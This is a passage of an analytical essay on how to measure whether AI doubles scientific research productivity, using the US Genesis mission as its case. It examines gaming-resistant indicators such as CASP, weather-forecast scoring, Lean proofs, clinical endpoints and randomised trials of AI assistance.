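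Suppose that research productivity rises smoothly and doubles by 2035, as promised, while effort stays constant. With a delay of 6.5 years, the growth figures for 2035 would reflect research from the middle of 2028, when productivity was only 27% above its starting level. Growth in 2035 would be 1.27% instead of 1%, and the average over the whole decade would be about 1.05%. Bloom and colleagues use ten-year averages because growth fluctuates so much from year to year. Nobody could reliably detect a difference of 0.05 percentage points in such data, so the national accounts would hardly show that the goal had been met.

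Alston and Pardey's deeper objection is that knowledge wears out. When pests adapt to a resistant variety of wheat, for example, breeders have to develop another just to maintain harvests. In the models Alston and Pardey prefer, constant research spending eventually produces no growth, because all of it goes on replacing lost knowledge. They agree that growth per unit of research has fallen, by a factor of 38 on their own calculation, but deny that this shows researchers have become less productive.

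Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 transistors on a chip counts as much as going from one billion to two billion. They also concede that a more accurate title for their work might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Science may, however, be as fruitful as ever. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that markets have become worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity. If so, Genesis could double the output of laboratories and leave growth unchanged.

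The measure works better for single technologies, where the results are more direct, but the choice of input can still determine the result. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues divided the years of life saved by better survival by the amount of research. Productivity fell by only 0.6% a year when they measured research by the number of publications, but by more than 5% a year when they counted only publications on clinical trials.

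Bloom and colleagues count publications as an input when they calculate the productivity of cancer research, whereas Trump's order lists publications among the results. If the same number of scientists used AI to publish twice as many cancer papers, and patients lived no longer than they would have otherwise, research productivity would halve on Bloom and colleagues' measure but double on a count of papers per scientist.

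### Reading several indicators together

Since every measure has a serious flaw, some researchers propose combining them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over research on AI itself. These include how researchers spend their time, the share of spending that goes on computing instead of people, trials comparing the work of humans and AI, and how often people miss errors in what AI produces. Chan and colleagues say that no single metric is reliable, but that the metrics can make up for one another's weaknesses. Some of the information would be commercially sensitive, so they propose confidential reporting to governments or outside auditors.

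Suppose papers per scientist rise by 50% at a laboratory that uses AI. If the share of results that other laboratories confirm stays the same and scientists spend more time on experiments, productivity has probably risen. If the confirmed share falls and scientists spend the extra time correcting AI-written drafts, the laboratory is mostly producing more text.

Adding indicators helps only if they respond to different things, and Italian scientists could raise all three of the indicators used to judge them at once. A set of indicators for Genesis would need to include some that extra papers cannot improve, such as the time a whole project takes or the range of topics scientists study.

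Agrawal and colleagues offer a way to choose what to measure. They treat scientific productivity as the productivity of four stages multiplied together: asking questions, generating ideas, designing experiments or materials, and testing. An improvement of about 19% in every stage would double the total, because 1.19 to the fourth power is about 2. But suppose AI doubled productivity in design and also drew scientists towards such similar questions that productivity in asking questions halved. The total would not change, yet a programme that measured only design would report that it had met its goal.

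### What could be tested by 2035

| Meaning of "double" | What a test would need | Possible by 2035? |
|---|---|---|
| Papers or citations per researcher | Existing databases, corrected for growth in the total number of papers | Yes, but passing would prove little about knowledge |
| Speed or cost of a defined task, such as finding and testing an alloy | A starting figure and a definition of when the task is finished | Yes, where enough projects finish in time |
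| Improvement in one technology per effective researcher | Yearly data on performance and research spending | Partly, in fields where results reach use within a few years |
| Productivity of all American R&D | Growth data well beyond 2035, and agreement on delays | No |
| Impact on health and living standards | Long-term outcomes | No |

Evaluators could track breadth of topics every year with Hao and colleagues' method, although it does not belong in the table because nobody has promised to double it. A fall in breadth would be a warning that papers or citations were rising at the expense of less popular subjects.

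The second row is the most useful for judging Genesis, and it fits several of the mission's challenges better than the headline goal does. If developing an alloy took 100 weeks in 2025 and similar projects take 50 weeks in 2035, the speed has doubled, and anyone can check the result. A doubling in ten or twenty such tasks would be good evidence that AI-assisted research had become much faster. It would not show that the productivity of American R&D as a whole had doubled, because the department would have chosen the tasks and most research would lie outside them.

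Failure would be easier to recognise than success. If whole projects took as long and cost as much in 2035 as in 2025, and their results were no better, it would be hard to argue that productivity had doubled, however many papers had been published. If the projects were twice as fast, economists would probably need until the 2040s to find out whether the country had become richer as a result.

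## Which indicators are hardest to game?

An indicator is hard to game if inflating it takes about as much work as earning it. This is one of five tests that a good indicator of scientific progress should pass:

1. An outsider can check it without relying on the programme's word.
2. Faking it costs about as much as achieving it, so cheating saves little work.
3. Someone wrote down its definition before the work began, so nobody can pick the most flattering definition afterwards.
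4. It counts every attempt, because a team that reports only its successes can look good just by trying often enough.
5. It lies close to the goal, so raising the indicator usually brings the goal nearer.

The fourth test is whether the number of attempts is reported. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians challenged AI models to prove ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their current research, in an exercise called First Proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that experts judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people. A model that solves a problem one time in five has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). That is enough for an expert who can recognise the right answer. Someone who can't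 should expect to be right one time in five, and needs to know the number of attempts to work that out.

No indicator in common use passes all five tests, but a few come close.

### Blind tests of protein structures

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories that are about to determine a protein's structure by experiment give the organisers the protein's sequence of amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Research groups predict its three-dimensional shape before the experimental result is public, and independent assessors compare the two. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the parts they judge.

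One of the main scores, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of four percentages, the shares of the protein's amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their experimental positions. If the shares are 70%, 85%, 95% and 100%, the score is 87.5.

In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 pushed the median score of the best prediction for each protein above 90. The contest's organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, wrote in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2026) that it had largely solved the problem for single protein chains. The result was convincing because DeepMind could not choose the proteins, look up the answers or withdraw its failures afterwards. The same accuracy on proteins DeepMind had chosen itself would have been much weaker evidence.

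CASP has also corrected optimistic claims. Its organisers mention claims that deep learning, the technique behind AlphaFold, had also solved the structures of RNA and DNA. In 2024 they tested predictions for 42 RNA targets. Almost all were poor unless a related structure was already known, and the best deep-learning entries were no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that the Protein Data Bank holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures to learn from.

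For single proteins, scores hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, although AlphaFold 3 came out in between. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that entrants did not miss the overall fold of any target. Most predictions are now probably as close to the experimental structures as experimental error allows, so this score can no longer measure progress. A programme could report a median score above 90 in every future round without improving anything.

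Predictions of protein complexes, which are several molecules fitted together, can still improve. More than 30% of these targets were very difficult in 2024, and each group got only about a quarter of the difficult ones right, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Many of the difficult targets were antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise, which are very important for drug design.

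The organisers therefore aimed the 2026 round at the weak areas, including antibodies, drug-like molecules, RNA, and proteins of more than 1,000 amino acids. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report for China's state news agency that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin won several first places, including for antibody complexes. The report gives ranks but no scores, and a team can come first on antibodies while getting most of them wrong if every other team did worse. CASP also ranks entries separately by category, stage and whether a computer made the prediction without human help, so several teams can truthfully claim a first place.

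The contest has other weaknesses. Some categories are small, and in 2024 there were only eight antibody targets, so a single target moved a group's success rate by 12.5 percentage points. The organisers' progress charts use any group's best prediction for each target. In 2024 these predictions were together better than any single group's results, and a biologist with a new protein cannot know in advance which group will have the best answer.

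CASP also needs outside funding. Its co-founder John Moult told the news site STAT in 2025 that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to support the contest for about a year, according to a forum post by boboviz (2025). The US National Institutes of Health also sponsors it. Funding the contest doesn't give an entrant access to the hidden answers, but organisers who depend on that money might hesitate to choose categories in which the entrant does badly. The categories for 2026 show no sign of this.

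A blind test also stops being blind once the answers are published. In late 2026, people began to claim that general-purpose AI models were overtaking specialised ones such as AlphaFold, partly because the general-purpose models had beaten the best automated methods of the early CASP rounds on the same problems. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that these models are remembering biological data from their training. Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that AI agents predicted structures reasonably well with database search and much less well without it. Searching a database is legitimate, since AlphaFold also uses databases of related proteins. But the answers to the early rounds have been public for decades, so a high score on them may reflect data leakage.

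### Daily weather forecasts

A weather forecast is a blind test because it is issued before the outcome is known and cannot be changed afterwards. A forecasting centre also issues so many forecasts that a few lucky ones have little effect on its average score. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which 35 countries support, has run an AI system alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. In July 2025 it added an AI ensemble, a set of forecasts that together indicate how uncertain the weather is.

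Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI system's errors in 2025 were typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based system. For rain, the AI system gained half a day to a day, so its six-day forecast was about as good as a physics-based forecast for five to five and a half days. The AI system predicted the paths of tropical cyclones much better but underestimated their strength. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* explains that the AI system also uses a coarser grid, with points 31 km apart instead of 9 km, and that the physics-based model remains indispensable for fine detail. ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026, so the gap may have changed since.

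This is good evidence that AI has improved a scientific service, and the size of the gain is believable. The gain is far smaller than the thousandfold accelerations officials like to quote, although AI forecasts also need only a fraction of the computing.

People can still disagree about which scoring rule to use, especially for extreme weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do better when the scoring covered only cases where a record was broken, but the AI models generally did better under rules that also penalised false alarms.

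Scoring forecasters only on extreme days rewards those who exaggerate, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose that 98 summer days reach 30 °C and two reach 42 °C. A careful forecaster gets the ordinary days right and predicts 38 °C for the two hot ones. An alarmist predicts 42 °C every day. On each hot day, the careful forecaster's squared error is 4² = 16 and the alarmist's is 0. Over all 100 days, the careful forecaster's average squared error is 0.32 and the alarmist's is about 141.

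The alternative scoring rules also favour some errors over others. One that Biegert and colleagues tested can penalise false alarms three times as heavily as missed records. If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 38 °C on a day that reaches 42 °C receives a penalty of 4 points, while a forecast of 42 °C on a day that reaches 38 °C receives 12. The AI models mostly missed records and the physics-based model mostly raised false alarms, so which scored better depended largely on the choice of rule.

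Part of the trouble is that AI and physics-based weather models aim at different things. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30 °C or 40 °C. An AI model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 35 °C, for an expected squared error of 25. A single run of a physics-based model will predict one of the two temperatures and be exactly right half the time and 10 °C off the other half, for an expected squared error of 50. The AI model scores better but never predicts the hot day. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) blame such comparisons for many of the reported failings of AI. When they compared ensembles, AI beat ECMWF's physics-based system on record heat in every region and at every forecast length they considered.

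Which forecast scores better can even depend on what counts as the true weather. ECMWF found that its AI ensemble could look worse than the physics-based one in the first days of a forecast when it scored both against the physics-based system's own estimate of the weather. The disadvantage disappeared when it used measurements from weather stations and balloons, except for wind near the ground, where the physics-based ensemble was better even against the stations. An agency that has to report good news could probably find a combination of variable, region and scoring rule that shows it, so the rule must be fixed in advance along with the indicator.

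In the AI Weather Quest, a competition ECMWF launched in August 2025, teams submit forecasts in real time for three and four weeks ahead. ECMWF publishes their scores every week under common rules. More than 45 teams took part in the first year. The baseline is climatology, which means predicting whatever is usual for the place and time of year. Anyone can compute it, and it is surprisingly hard to beat weeks ahead. ECMWF reported that many of the strongest entries in the first two rounds combined machine learning with physics-based forecasts.

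### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Faking a proof of a given statement is therefore about as hard as finding one. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check.

This mattered in the autumn of 2026, when AI produced proofs that nobody could read. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Liu, the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. Reading it at 50 lines a minute without stopping would take 236 days.

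A proof-checking program checks only the statement it receives. For example, it would accept a proof that every even number from 4 to 1,000,000 is the sum of two primes, but this would not prove Goldbach's conjecture, which covers all even numbers above 2. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. A committee of five physicists did this for OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in their November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish the announced result. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

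The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Lean cannot detect this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the ideas. An agency that counted proved theorems would give the AI all the credit for Yang–Mills, including the share owed to earlier physicists and mathematicians.

Even a carefully written definition can miss what people wanted. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Its official wording lets a solver apply an outside force to the fluid. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that a breakdown can occur with such a force. The company said this settled the problem as officially worded but that it would not claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Scientific American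 judged that the problem as written was solved, but not the problem many experts had in mind. Two months later Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof without the force. They have not released its numerical part, which outsiders would need to check the whole argument.

Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is new or important. Liu gives an example of each. In January, AI solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but one had already appeared in a Chinese contest in 2012. In July, Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, but experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

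OpenAI did better on the fourth test in October, when it released 722 manuscripts and disclosed that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Liu groups the manuscripts into 372 families of results. If each family settles one problem, the success rate is about 9%, which readers could not have estimated from the successes alone. About half of the manuscripts had not been verified at release, and within days OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error and revised fourteen others, so the true rate is probably somewhat lower.

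Proof checking covers only claims that people can state exactly, which excludes most of Genesis's goals. For example, software cannot certify that an alloy will last 30 years in a reactor.

### Clinical endpoints and independent replication

Medicine has the strictest version of the third test. Before a drug trial starts, the company states which result will decide whether the drug works (the main endpoint) and how doctors will measure it. In the best trials, patients receive the drug or a placebo at random, and neither they nor their doctors know which.

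The most advanced AI-designed drug candidate is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, the volume of air that patients could force out in one breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 in the placebo group. But the trial's main endpoint was safety, and each group had only about 18 patients, so chance could account for part of the difference. Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a much more demanding Phase 3 trial in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Britain's 100-day target stops before any human trial begins, and most drugs that enter human trials fail.

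A successful Phase 3 trial would be extremely expensive to fake, and its result matters directly to patients. It would still not prove that AI made the drug better or faster to develop. The trial may also measure a proxy, such as breath volume in place of a longer or more comfortable life. Trials can also be gamed when nobody compares the published report with the original plan. The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, made that comparison for 67 trials in leading medical journals. Only nine had reported their outcomes correctly. The others had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without disclosing the change.

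Outside medicine, the nearest equivalent is replication by a laboratory that shares no staff, money or co-authors with the original one. This filters out lucky results, because the second laboratory has no reason to have the same luck, but it is slow. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. After eight years it had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, partly because the papers described their methods too briefly and some of the original researchers did not help. Where the original experiment showed a positive effect, the effect in the repeat was typically 85% smaller.

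A failed replication does not prove that the original result was wrong, since the second team may have lacked the skill or the right equipment. Teams can also game replication if they nominate the results for others to repeat, because they will nominate the safest. Choosing results at random works better and is cheaper than repeating everything. If six of a programme's 30 main results are wrong, repeating five at random has a 70% chance of including at least one wrong result.

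### Fixed specifications and unpaid users

When a goal is easier to state as a product than as a discovery, a programme can specify what the product must do and measure the time or money it takes to get there. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to build a craft that could carry three people to 100 km and fly it twice within two weeks. Requiring a second flight helped guard against a lucky win. SpaceShipOne won in October 2004, carrying a pilot and ballast in place of the passengers.

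The specification did not mention affordable tickets or a regular service, and the company that took over the technology did not fly its first commercial customers until 2023. Anything a specification leaves out may be neglected in the same way. A reactor finished in half the time is a success only if it meets the same safety rules and produces the same power. *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which launched the Trump administration's Genesis mission, allows agencies to hold prize competitions, so the mission could use indicators of this kind.

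Use by people the programme does not pay is a good sign that a tool is valuable, because they suffer the consequences if it is bad. Weather centres have started to use AI models in daily operations while keeping their physics-based models, so they can go back if the AI models perform poorly. This is stronger evidence than thousands of registered accounts. But use also depends on fashion and price. If the Department of Energy gives scientists free access to a commercial model, their use does not show that they would have paid for it. Genesis already involves 369 institutions, so it will have trouble finding users in the United States whom it does not pay, but foreign laboratories and companies outside the mission could count.

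### The Genesis order under the same tests

The order calls for a report "describing" six items but gives no definitions or units for them. The table applies the five tests to those items as the order words them, and to the counts that science programmes most often publish. A dash means the test does not apply. The ratings are judgements, and several would improve if a department published clear definitions.

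| Indicator | Outsider can check | Costly to fake | Defined beforehand | Every attempt counted | Close to the goal | Easiest way to inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reporting items in the order* | | | | | | |
| 1. Status and capabilities of the Platform | Partly | Partly | No | – | No | Call a partly working system operational |
| 2. Integration of laboratories and partners | No | No | No | – | No | Count a signed agreement as a connection |
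| 3. User engagement and training | No | No | No | – | No | Count everyone who opened an online course |
| 4. Research efforts and results | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Describe the best few projects, and count predictions as discoveries |
| 5. Partnerships and commercialisation | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Include deals that companies would have made anyway |
| 6. Needs for authority or support | No | No | No | – | No | Blame missed goals on a lack of powers or money |
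| *Usual counts* | | | | | | |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | No | Quote the speed for low-precision arithmetic |
| Dataset size | Partly | No | No | – | No | Add simulated or duplicate data |
| Users | No | No | No | – | No | Count automated log-ins as people |
| Papers | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Split one finding into several papers |
| Patents | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Count applications instead of granted patents |
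| Benchmark scores | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Report the best of many runs, or train on the test questions |

The fourth item, "research efforts and outcomes achieved", is the most important because it is the only one about science itself. A conscientious official could include failed projects among the efforts, but nothing requires this, and the phrase "outcomes achieved" encourages officials to list only successes. A reader of such a list would not know whether ten advances came from 12 projects or from 297.

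Computing power is the hardest of the usual counts to game, although it has a loophole. Computers can do many more calculations per second if each number has fewer digits. This works for AI models but not for many scientific simulations, so the same machine can have an "AI speed" several times its speed on the standard test. Both figures are correct, but they should not appear in the same chart. Dataset size has a similar problem, because the order lists synthetic data made on the department's computers among the data for the Platform. This data can help train models, but a laboratory can produce as much of it as its electricity supply allows.

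Patents are harder to game than papers because an examiner has to accept them and the applicant has to pay. They are still an imperfect measure of progress, since most patents never earn their owners much money. Benchmark scores vary most in how easily they can be gamed. They are easy to inflate on a public test with old questions, but they are among the best indicators available when an outside body runs a blind test.

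### Slow, narrow or expensive

The indicators that are hardest to game are usually slow, expensive or narrow in scope. A Phase 3 trial takes years and tens of millions of dollars. The cancer replications took eight years and covered only a quarter of the planned experiments. CASP reports every two years on one kind of problem. Proof checking is fast, but it works only for mathematics and software. The counts in the table are ready in time for an annual report and cover every field, which is largely why agencies use them.

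Weather forecasting seems to escape this trade-off. Its scores are fast, cheap and hard to fake because people measure the weather every day for other reasons. CASP has the same advantage, because laboratories would determine the protein structures anyway. A cheap blind test is possible wherever someone will soon produce the answer regardless of the test. Some of the Genesis challenges meet this condition. The Department of Energy's statistical agency publishes hourly American electricity demand, so it could score an AI forecast for the power grid a day later. Nuclear cleanup does not meet it, because nobody will know for decades whether a method of storing waste has worked.

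An overseer who trusted only the strongest indicators would therefore favour some fields over others. Blind tests tend to exist where data are plentiful, so paying for scores on them could push AI research further towards the data-rich topics where it is already concentrated, and away from subjects such as rare diseases, where even real progress would have weaker evidence.

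## How can an evaluator tell what the AI added?

An indicator can be precise, honestly reported and hard to fake, and still rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose a laboratory confirmed 20 new catalysts in 2025, adopted an AI system that December, and confirmed 30 in 2026. During 2026 it also hired two chemists and bought a better furnace. The AI's contribution is 30 minus the counterfactual, which is the number the laboratory would have confirmed that year without the AI. If the counterfactual is 28, the AI added two catalysts, not the full increase of ten.

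An evaluator cannot observe what a laboratory would have achieved without the AI, so they have to estimate it, usually from similar people or projects that did without it. The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on how similar those people or projects are to the ones using the AI. Blind tests such as CASP established that AlphaFold's predictions are accurate, but not what biologists would have discovered without them. Growth figures for the whole economy mix the effects of AI with those of everything else.

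### Programmers who only felt faster

Random assignment gives the fairest comparison, because a coin toss does not favour talented people or easy tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task.

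The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and economists who had read the study design predicted 39%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, the programmers still estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so the 19% figure is out of date. The gap between users' impressions and their actual results still matters for Genesis, because Gil named scientists' adoption of AI models as a measure of success. Adoption is evidence that people like a tool, but these programmers would have reported a gain when there was a loss.

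Other trials from the same period found gains. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) reports that in three randomised experiments with 4,867 professional developers, an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%, with larger gains for the less experienced. Both results may be right, since the people and the work differed. But Becker and colleagues point out that a count of tasks can also rise when people split one job into several. They prevented this in their own trial by having the programmers define every task before it was randomly assigned.

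METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that developers worked faster with AI, by 18% among the ten who had returned from the first trial (range from 38% faster to 9% slower) and by 4% among the 47 newcomers (range from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both ranges include the possibility that AI made no difference to speed.

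METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken.

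If developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most, an experiment can miss most of its effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on five of them and nine hours on the other five, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 50. If the developer withholds the five tasks with the large savings to avoid doing them by hand, the experiment will show a saving of only 10%, from 50 hours to 45. This may have affected the 2025 trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* of holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

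METR has also tried methods that take less work. In an analysis of 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff (METR, 2026), an AI model estimated how long each task would have taken a person without AI. Compared with the time actually spent, this gave time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. However, the time without AI is a guess, and the transcripts cover only tasks that people chose to give to AI. In a METR survey (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result.

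### Trials in laboratories and on papers

Randomised trials of AI in scientific work are still rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one that tested whether AI would give beginners practical skills that could be misused. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned access to either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, and spent eight weeks on a set of biology tasks without human guidance.

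In one biology trial, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with modest harm or a large benefit. Because the participants were beginners, the trial does not show what AI does for trained biologists.

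Over the eight weeks, people without AI grew more confident that it would have helped them, while those who had it grew less confident that it was helping. As in METR's first trial, people were unreliable judges of AI's effect when they could not compare the same work done with and without it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial 200 times larger. For a random half of 31,020 preprints posted in the first half of 2024, the team emailed the authors AI-written comments. Over the next month, these authors posted 12.55% more revised versions than those who received nothing, or one extra revision for every 200 papers. The effect was largest where authors had less access to feedback, for example in countries where English is not an official language. A revision does not prove that a paper got better, and the email may simply have reminded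 some authors of their paper.

Trials of AI have problems that drug trials mostly avoid. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials. One described a company update that made a model refuse requests it had previously accepted. In a study that lasts three months, early and late participants may therefore use different versions of the model. Participants also know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how hard they work.

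The most serious problem is that members of the comparison group can use AI anyway. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the study's laptops and network, and only four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using it. Nobody could enforce such a block on scientists in their own laboratories for two years. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises giving both groups the same software, with the AI features switched off for one group, and logging what everyone does.

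Another solution is to use a comparison group that also has AI. A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, compares early-career economists who have a specialised AI research tool with others who have only general-purpose AI. This measures what the specialised tool adds to the AI that scientists already use, which is probably closer to what a government needs to know before paying for one.

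Trials that compare people with and without AI also take significantly more effort than staff surveys or automated tests, according to Chan and colleagues. But leaving out the comparison group makes the results harder to interpret. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a 100-minute session in which twelve researchers used AI tools. The paper acknowledges that, without a group working unaided, it cannot separate the effects of AI from those of time pressure or inexperience.

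### Just above and just below the line

Most public programmes choose winners by merit, so the winners would probably have done better than the losers even without the money. An evaluator can solve this problem by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cut-off, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. If a funder ranks 11 applicants and pays for two, the second and third are probably much alike, but only the second gets a grant.

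Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared firms on either side of the cutoff for winning the Department of Energy's small-business grants. Officials ranked the firms in each competition, and a separate office decided how many would win. Because the officials did not know where the cutoff would fall, they could not adjust the rankings to place a favoured firm just above it. Howell also checked that firms on either side had been similar before the award.

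Howell's later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (2019), covers more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. A first-phase grant of up to $150,000 had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect of winning a first-phase grant |
|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by later citations | +250% |
| Employees | +19% |
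| Total payroll | +29% |
| Average pay | +11% |
| Revenue | +15% |

The grants also raised the share of firms that later received venture capital from 10% to 19%, according to a 2014 draft of Howell's paper. The gains were larger for young firms. Each earlier award reduced a grant's effect on patents by about 20%.

The second phase, worth up to $1 million, achieved far less per dollar and had no detectable effect on jobs, pay or revenue. Each competition had too few applicants to use the cut-off, so Howell had to compare all winners with all losers, which tends to make a grant look more effective than it is. Howell notes in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that nearly 40% of first-phase winners did not apply for the second phase.

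Genesis has a similar structure, with nine-month awards followed by much larger ones for a few teams. It turned away more than 4,700 proposals in its first round, and some must have come close to winning. If the department kept its rankings, a researcher could, in a few years and at little cost, compare the projects that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. The method would work less well if officials had departed from the rankings, for example to balance topics or regions. It also measures the effect only on projects near the cutoff, and the best proposals may have gained more or less.

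A larger difficulty is that a Genesis award combines money, computing, AI tools and an official seal of approval, so comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off measures the effect of the whole package. Santoleri and colleagues separated two of these parts in a European grant scheme, where some firms received a mark of quality without any money. The mark alone did not improve their performance. To isolate the effect of the AI, the department would also need a comparison with grants of the same size that did not require AI.

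### What AlphaFold changed

When a tool is free to everyone, no cutoff separates people who won access from people who didn't, but evaluators can match users with non-users who had similar careers beforehand. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that tests innovation policies, did this for AlphaFold 2 with data on 5 million papers, patents and protein structures. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, found that researchers who built on the model submitted experimentally determined structures at a rate 45–49% higher than the baseline, but published only 2.5% more papers.

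Matching can account only for differences that appear in the data. A laboratory may have adopted AlphaFold because it had just won a large grant, and the grant may have produced the extra structures. The report says that it cannot establish strict causal links for this reason. It also treats citing AlphaFold as a sign of using it, which probably overstates use.

Innovation Growth Lab carried out the study as an independent assessment and acknowledges support from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind (2025) then announced that the study suggested an increase of over 40% in "novel" structures. This merges two findings, because the 45–49% figure covers all structures and the report measures their novelty separately.

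In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared proteins instead of people. Before July 2021, laboratories had determined the structures of about 8% of the 570,000 best-documented proteins. AlphaFold's predictions added little for these, but gave biologists their first detailed picture of most of the others. Hill and Stein could therefore use difference-in-differences, the method other researchers had used to compare English and Scottish waiting times.

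Researchers found that basic research on the newly predicted proteins rose by 16–25% relative to a comparison group, with the gap reaching 35–40% by 2024. Early tests of possible drugs showed no such shift, though those data are noisy. Trends in the two groups had been similar before 2021. By 2024, papers on the newly predicted proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes an unrelated cause less plausible.

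A relative increase can occur without any additional research. If there are 100 papers a year on each group of proteins, and scientists switch topics so that ten papers move from the well-known group to the newly predicted one, the counts become 90 and 110. The second group is then 22% ahead, although the total is still 200. The design provides good evidence that AlphaFold changed what scientists studied, but it can't show how much of the change was additional research.

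Hill and Stein also found that the total number of structures determined by experiment hardly changed after AlphaFold. This is hard to reconcile with a gain of nearly half among its users. If a third of the researchers had become 45% more productive and the rest had not changed, the total would have risen by 15%. Part of the matched difference therefore probably reflects existing differences between researchers who adopted AlphaFold and those who didn't, although the two studies counted structures differently. AlphaFold did change how the experiments were done. For structures that had no close known relative and were solved by the most common method, researchers came to use its predictions as a starting point more than half the time.

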